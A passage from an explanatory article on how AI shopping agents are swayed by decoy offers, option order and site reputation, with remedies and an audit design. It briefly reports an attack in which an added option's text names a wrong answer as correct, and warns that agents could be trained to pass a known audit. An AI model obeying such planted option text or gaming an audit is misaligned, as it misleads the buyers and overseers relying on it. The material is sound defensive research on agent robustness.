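4. The model chooses from the remaining offers several times, in different orders.
5. The agent repeats the choice with offers added or removed. If its preference between the same two offers keeps changing, it asks the owner.

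Nobody appears to have tested all five steps together, but there is some evidence on each. One step, a common format, should reduce the influence of wording. When Buecheler and colleagues had one product's description rewritten in 12 truthful ways, GPT-4o would accept a price 2.3% to 8.0% higher, depending on the version. Registries of software tools could require a common format from every seller.

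### Deleting the decoy

Supplier B ($120, 5 days) is cheaper and faster than C ($130, 6 days), so the software deletes C. The model then reads only A ($100, 10 days) and B, so C cannot affect its choice.

The software should delete an offer if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Requiring the offer to be worse on every attribute would be too strict, because the print-only decoy in the magazine example ties with the bundle on price and would stay on the list. Adding an inferior offer never changes the filtered list, because the new offer is deleted and any offer it beats is also beaten by whichever offer beat the new one.

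The filter can't bring back an offer that C pushed off the platform's shortlist. If the platform shows four pumps and C took the place of one at $95, deleting C leaves three, and the agent has to request another. The agent should also keep a record of C, without showing it to the model, in case B sells out.

### What gets past the filter

Suppose C comes with a 25-month warranty and B with a 24-month one. B no longer beats C on everything, so the agent keeps C. The owner could set a minimum difference that counts, or the agent could work out how much the extra month would have to be worth to make C the better choice. C costs $10 more and arrives a day later, so if the owner values a day's earlier delivery at $4, the answer is more than $14. Most owners would let the agent delete C, but a minimum difference can also remove an offer that somebody has good reason to want.

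The filter deletes fewer offers when each offer has more attributes. If each attribute were a separate coin toss between two offers, one offer would beat the other on every attribute half the time with two attributes, but only about 3% of the time with six.

An extreme offer also stays on the menu. Supplier D charges $140 for same-day delivery, which makes B the middle option. The agent can't delete D, because an owner whose workshop has stopped may need same-day delivery. Many ordinary menus place an option between two extremes. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), for example, predicts that people will favour an ad-supported AI plan placed between a limited free plan and an ad-free subscription.

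Calculating a total cost for each offer would prevent a compromise effect. At $2 a day, A costs $120, B $130 and D $140, so A is cheaper than B whether or not D is offered. But the agent needs to know what a day is worth to calculate this.

Hidden fees can make the filter delete the better offer. Suppose B adds $12 at checkout, while another supplier charges $125 in total for the same five-day delivery. B has the lower listed price, so the software deletes the other supplier, which would have saved the owner $7. The agent therefore has to find each offer's full price before filtering, which may mean taking every offer to the checkout page.

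Missing facts are harder to handle. If C doesn't state a delivery time, the software can't tell whether B beats it. Assuming the worst penalises careless but honest sellers, and assuming an average value rewards sellers who leave out bad news.

### When the agent fills a gap with the seller's reputation

Models sometimes fill such gaps with assumptions about the seller. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured products from Walmart, but only two favoured those from Target.

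This preference for certain sites could outweigh a real difference between items. The researchers also compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. The worse item typically won 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. When the sites were reversed, the worse item won 2% of the time.

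Song and colleagues then tested remedies on five models, using pairs of products that met the same requirements but often lacked a price. The table shows how often each model chose the product from the favoured site. An unbiased model would choose it half the time.

| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both | Told that the site says nothing about price | Told that the other site is usually cheap |
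|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Adding the price helped every model, but only two improved by more than eight points. The general instruction had almost no effect. The instruction about the other site worked better for most models, but it replaces one bias with another, and the developer has to know which site the model is biased against.

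Hiding web addresses and site names also narrowed the gap between favoured and disfavoured sites by about 12 points on average. But it prevents the agent from considering a shop's record on refunds or fakes, which a buyer might care about.

Changing the training data worked best. Song and colleagues studied three small models that initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54–63% of pairs of equally good products. Training them on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time lowered that rate to 50–52%. Training them on examples in which Amazon had the better product 80% of the time raised it to about 80%. A developer who trains an agent on real purchases could easily create such a preference by accident.

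### Asking before looking

The agent can't calculate total costs until it knows what the user wants. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a prompt for a shopping agent requires it to ask when preferences are unclear. The agent may buy a product only if every listed feature suits the user, and otherwise it must buy nothing. Because the agent judges each product separately under this rule, a decoy can't make an unsuitable product acceptable, but the rule doesn't help the agent choose between two suitable products.

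Li, who showed that a slanted question can steer a purchase, also tested a rule for when the assistant should ask another question. After each answer, the assistant considers every set of preferences consistent with that answer and calculates the most the user could lose from each purchase. If every purchase could lose the user more than a set limit, it asks a neutral question. This happened in 60% of cases after a slanted question, and the extra question removed nearly all the harm. But starting with a neutral question worked just as well and took less of the user's time.

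In the pump example, suppose the owner says a day is worth between $3 and $5. Choosing the wrong pump could then cost the owner up to $5, because A costs $5 more than B overall if a day is worth $5, and $5 less if it is worth $3. An agent allowed to risk a $5 loss could buy either pump, and one with a lower limit should ask the owner.

The method has a flaw if the agent also uses it to choose what to buy. Once D is on the menu, the largest possible loss is $10 for A and for D, but still $5 for B. The agent would then buy B because D made it the middle option, which is a compromise effect even though the agent calculated carefully. With these prices, an owner who puts the same value on every day saved should never strictly prefer B, because A is best below $4 a day and D is best above $4. The agent should therefore use the possible loss only to decide whether to ask.

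People may not know their preferences before they see what is for sale. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users form preferences as well as ask about the ones they already have. But sellers can influence preferences that a buyer forms while reading their offers. An agent could instead illustrate trade-offs with past prices or invented examples, then fix the criteria before it shows the current offers.

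### Changing the order and scoring offers separately

Running the same choice with the options in several orders and averaging the answers reduces position effects but doesn't remove them. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, pick the right label, web-page element or other option from a list. Shuffling the list once changed 12% of Gemma's answers and 20% of Qwen's. After the models were trained on shuffled lists, it changed about 7% for both. Averaging the trained models' answers over several orders lowered this to 2–3%, but required one run per option.

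Sorting the options alphabetically takes less computation and gives the same answer however the platform orders them. But sorting from Z to A instead changed 7–8% of the trained models' answers, so a seller could improve its position by changing its name.

None of these methods stops an added option from shifting the odds between the others. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proved that, if every option has some chance of being chosen, those odds stay fixed only under a rule that gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the menu, as the logit formula does. To see why, pick any option r and define every other option's score as the logarithm of its odds against r. If those odds are the same on every menu, so are the scores, and they determine all the shares. If C's text can affect B's score in a model, the model therefore can't guarantee fixed odds.

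Jev was noticeably less accurate when asked about each option separately, but Teng and colleagues found that a model trained to score options separately loses little accuracy. Their system, Prism-1, reads the request once and then scores each option without seeing the others. With Gemma, it was 79.5% accurate, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained to read the whole list. With Qwen, the figures were 78.0% and 77.9%. Reordering the options or adding another did not change Prism-1's choice among the original ones.

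Separate scoring also blocked a cruder attack, in which the researchers added an option whose text named a wrong answer as the correct one. This redirected none of Prism-1's decisions, compared with 3–55% of those made by the other methods tested.

Prism-1 was about four points less accurate than the list-reading models on a task missing from its training data. A seller could also still gain from posting duplicates. Each test had one right answer, whereas the right pump depends on what the owner wants.

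A buyer who can't retrain a model can compare offers two at a time, so that the choice between A and B can't depend on C. An offer that beats each of the others is a safe pick. Khan and colleagues found that when the decision model Laya chose wrongly from a full list, the right answer won every pairwise comparison in 22–38% of cases. The number of calls rises quickly, from 12 to compare four offers in both orders to 380 for 20 offers. If no offer beats all the others, the agent shouldn't just count wins, because a decoy gives an extra win to the offer it is meant to promote.

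### Whether reasoning helps

Models that reason before answering may have less need for these measures. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on four axioms of rational choice and found that the choices of models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more consistently. One test reversed the order of two options and checked whether the model still chose the same one, so the result is some evidence that reasoning reduces position effects.

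This research has little bearing on decoys. One of the four axioms, independence, concerns gambles, not added offers. If a model prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both gambles otherwise pay $10. A model could pass this test and still choose option B because decoy C was added. Reasoning also didn't stop emotional prompts from affecting models' choices. One reasoning model never chose to gamble when told to imagine even mild fear.

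*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described by average return and risk, but allowed them to answer only with a single letter. All 12 rejected an investment that was plainly worse than another, yet adding one still shifted the odds between the other two, so a model can recognise a bad offer and still be influenced by it. On an index where 1 means no shift, GPT-4o scored 0.30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 and the best model scored 0.92.

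Rankings were more stable than odds, and the shifts mattered mainly when the model was close to undecided. An index like this registers shifts in either direction, so a low score doesn't prove an attraction effect.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the models with the strongest position bias were also the most sensitive to added options. But the correlation between the two scores across their 12 models is only about 0.24, so a developer who fixes position bias shouldn't expect sensitivity to added options to disappear too. The research still lacks an experiment in which models reason at length about a menu with an inferior offer.

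### Advice that made people easier to sway

AI might also protect buyers by warning them about decoys while they make the choice themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team tested this on 3,793 adults in the UK and US. Its study, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), used a version of the magazine example, with web access at $59 and both the print-and-web bundle and the print-only decoy at $125. Half the participants saw the decoy, and some got advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

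Adding the print-only option reduced the share choosing web access by about 10 percentage points among people without advice and by about 30 points among those who saw the model's advice by default. BIT had predicted that advice would make the effect smaller.

When shown two options, the model warned that the expensive one was an "anchor" and steered people towards the cheap one. After a print-only option was added, it correctly explained that this option pushes people towards the bundle, but still recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. Software that removed the print-only option before the model saw it would have made the advice consistent, though not necessarily good.

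These figures are uncertain. BIT measured how much the cheap option's share fell, but without advice the bundle's share did not rise, so the people who left the cheap option chose print alone. Also, 94% of participants who started without advice finished, compared with only 70% of those shown advice by default. BIT calculates that in the worst case this difference in dropout could reverse the result.

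The same advice seemed to reduce other biases. The influence of money already spent fell from 29 points to 16, and the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome fell from 32 points to 10. A language model can evidently improve some human decisions and still make a decoy more effective. The advice came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is an old model, and a current one might give better advice.

### An audit for decoys

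A developer or regulator could test the finished agent, including any filter, with menus like the pump example. The control menu contains only A and B. B stays at $120 while A's price rises from $90 to $110 in steps of $5, so that some choices are close and others are not. The tester then adds one offer at a time.

| Added offer | Price and delivery | How A and B should fare |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than B only | $130, 6 days | No change |
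| Worse than A only | $1 more than A, 11 days | No change |
| Worse than both | $130, 11 days | No change |
| Worse than B except for one extra month of warranty | $130, 6 days | No change |
| Better than B but sold out | $115, 4 days | No change |
| Extreme | $140, same day | Either may lose share, but B must not gain |

The audit should cover at least 100 pairs of products of different kinds, because results for pumps may not apply to headphones. It should also include pairs that differ only in price, and an agent that can't reliably pick the cheaper product should fail. In the tests by Buecheler and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time, so its choices showed almost nothing about the products.

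The tester needs to run each two-offer menu in both orders and each three-offer menu in all six, then compare every three-offer menu with the two-offer control that lists A and B in the same order. If the tester can read the model's log-odds, as Buchanan and Foster could for open models, running both orders also makes it possible to cancel a constant preference for the first position. Suppose being listed first adds p to an offer's log-odds, and the model's preference for B over A adds b to B's. The log-odds of choosing the first offer over the second are p + b when B comes first and p − b when A does, and half the difference between them is b.

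The tester should also repeat each menu unchanged, because some answers vary by chance. Teng and colleagues found that at least one of ten added options moved Jev's answer to a different original option in 10.9% of cases, but repeating the unchanged question ten times also changed the answer in 5.1%.

For each added offer that should change nothing, the agent passes if it meets three conditions:

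- B's average share changes by less than five percentage points.
- The agent switches between A and B at most five points more often than when the tester repeats a menu unchanged.
- The price of A at which the agent stops choosing B moves by no more than $2.

The second condition is necessary because a decoy could help B in one order and hurt it in another, leaving the average unchanged. The third measures the buyer's loss from the decoy. For the extreme offer, the agent passes if B gains less than five points. These limits are judgement calls, and the tester should fix them before collecting data.

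A small test might miss a real effect, so finding no significant effect isn't enough for an agent to pass. For one of its tests, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within a limit set in advance. If the limit is a five-point change in B's share, the test needs about 1,700 independent choices with the added offer and as many without it for an unaffected agent to pass four times out of five. A two-point limit would take about 10,700 of each. Running this many choices is cheap with a decision model but could be expensive with an agent that browses full web pages.

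The provider should repeat the audit after every model update, and a regulator should keep its test menus secret so that nobody can train an agent to pass the audit. An agent that always buys the cheapest pump would pass, so the tester must also check that the agent follows instructions such as "I need it within a week".
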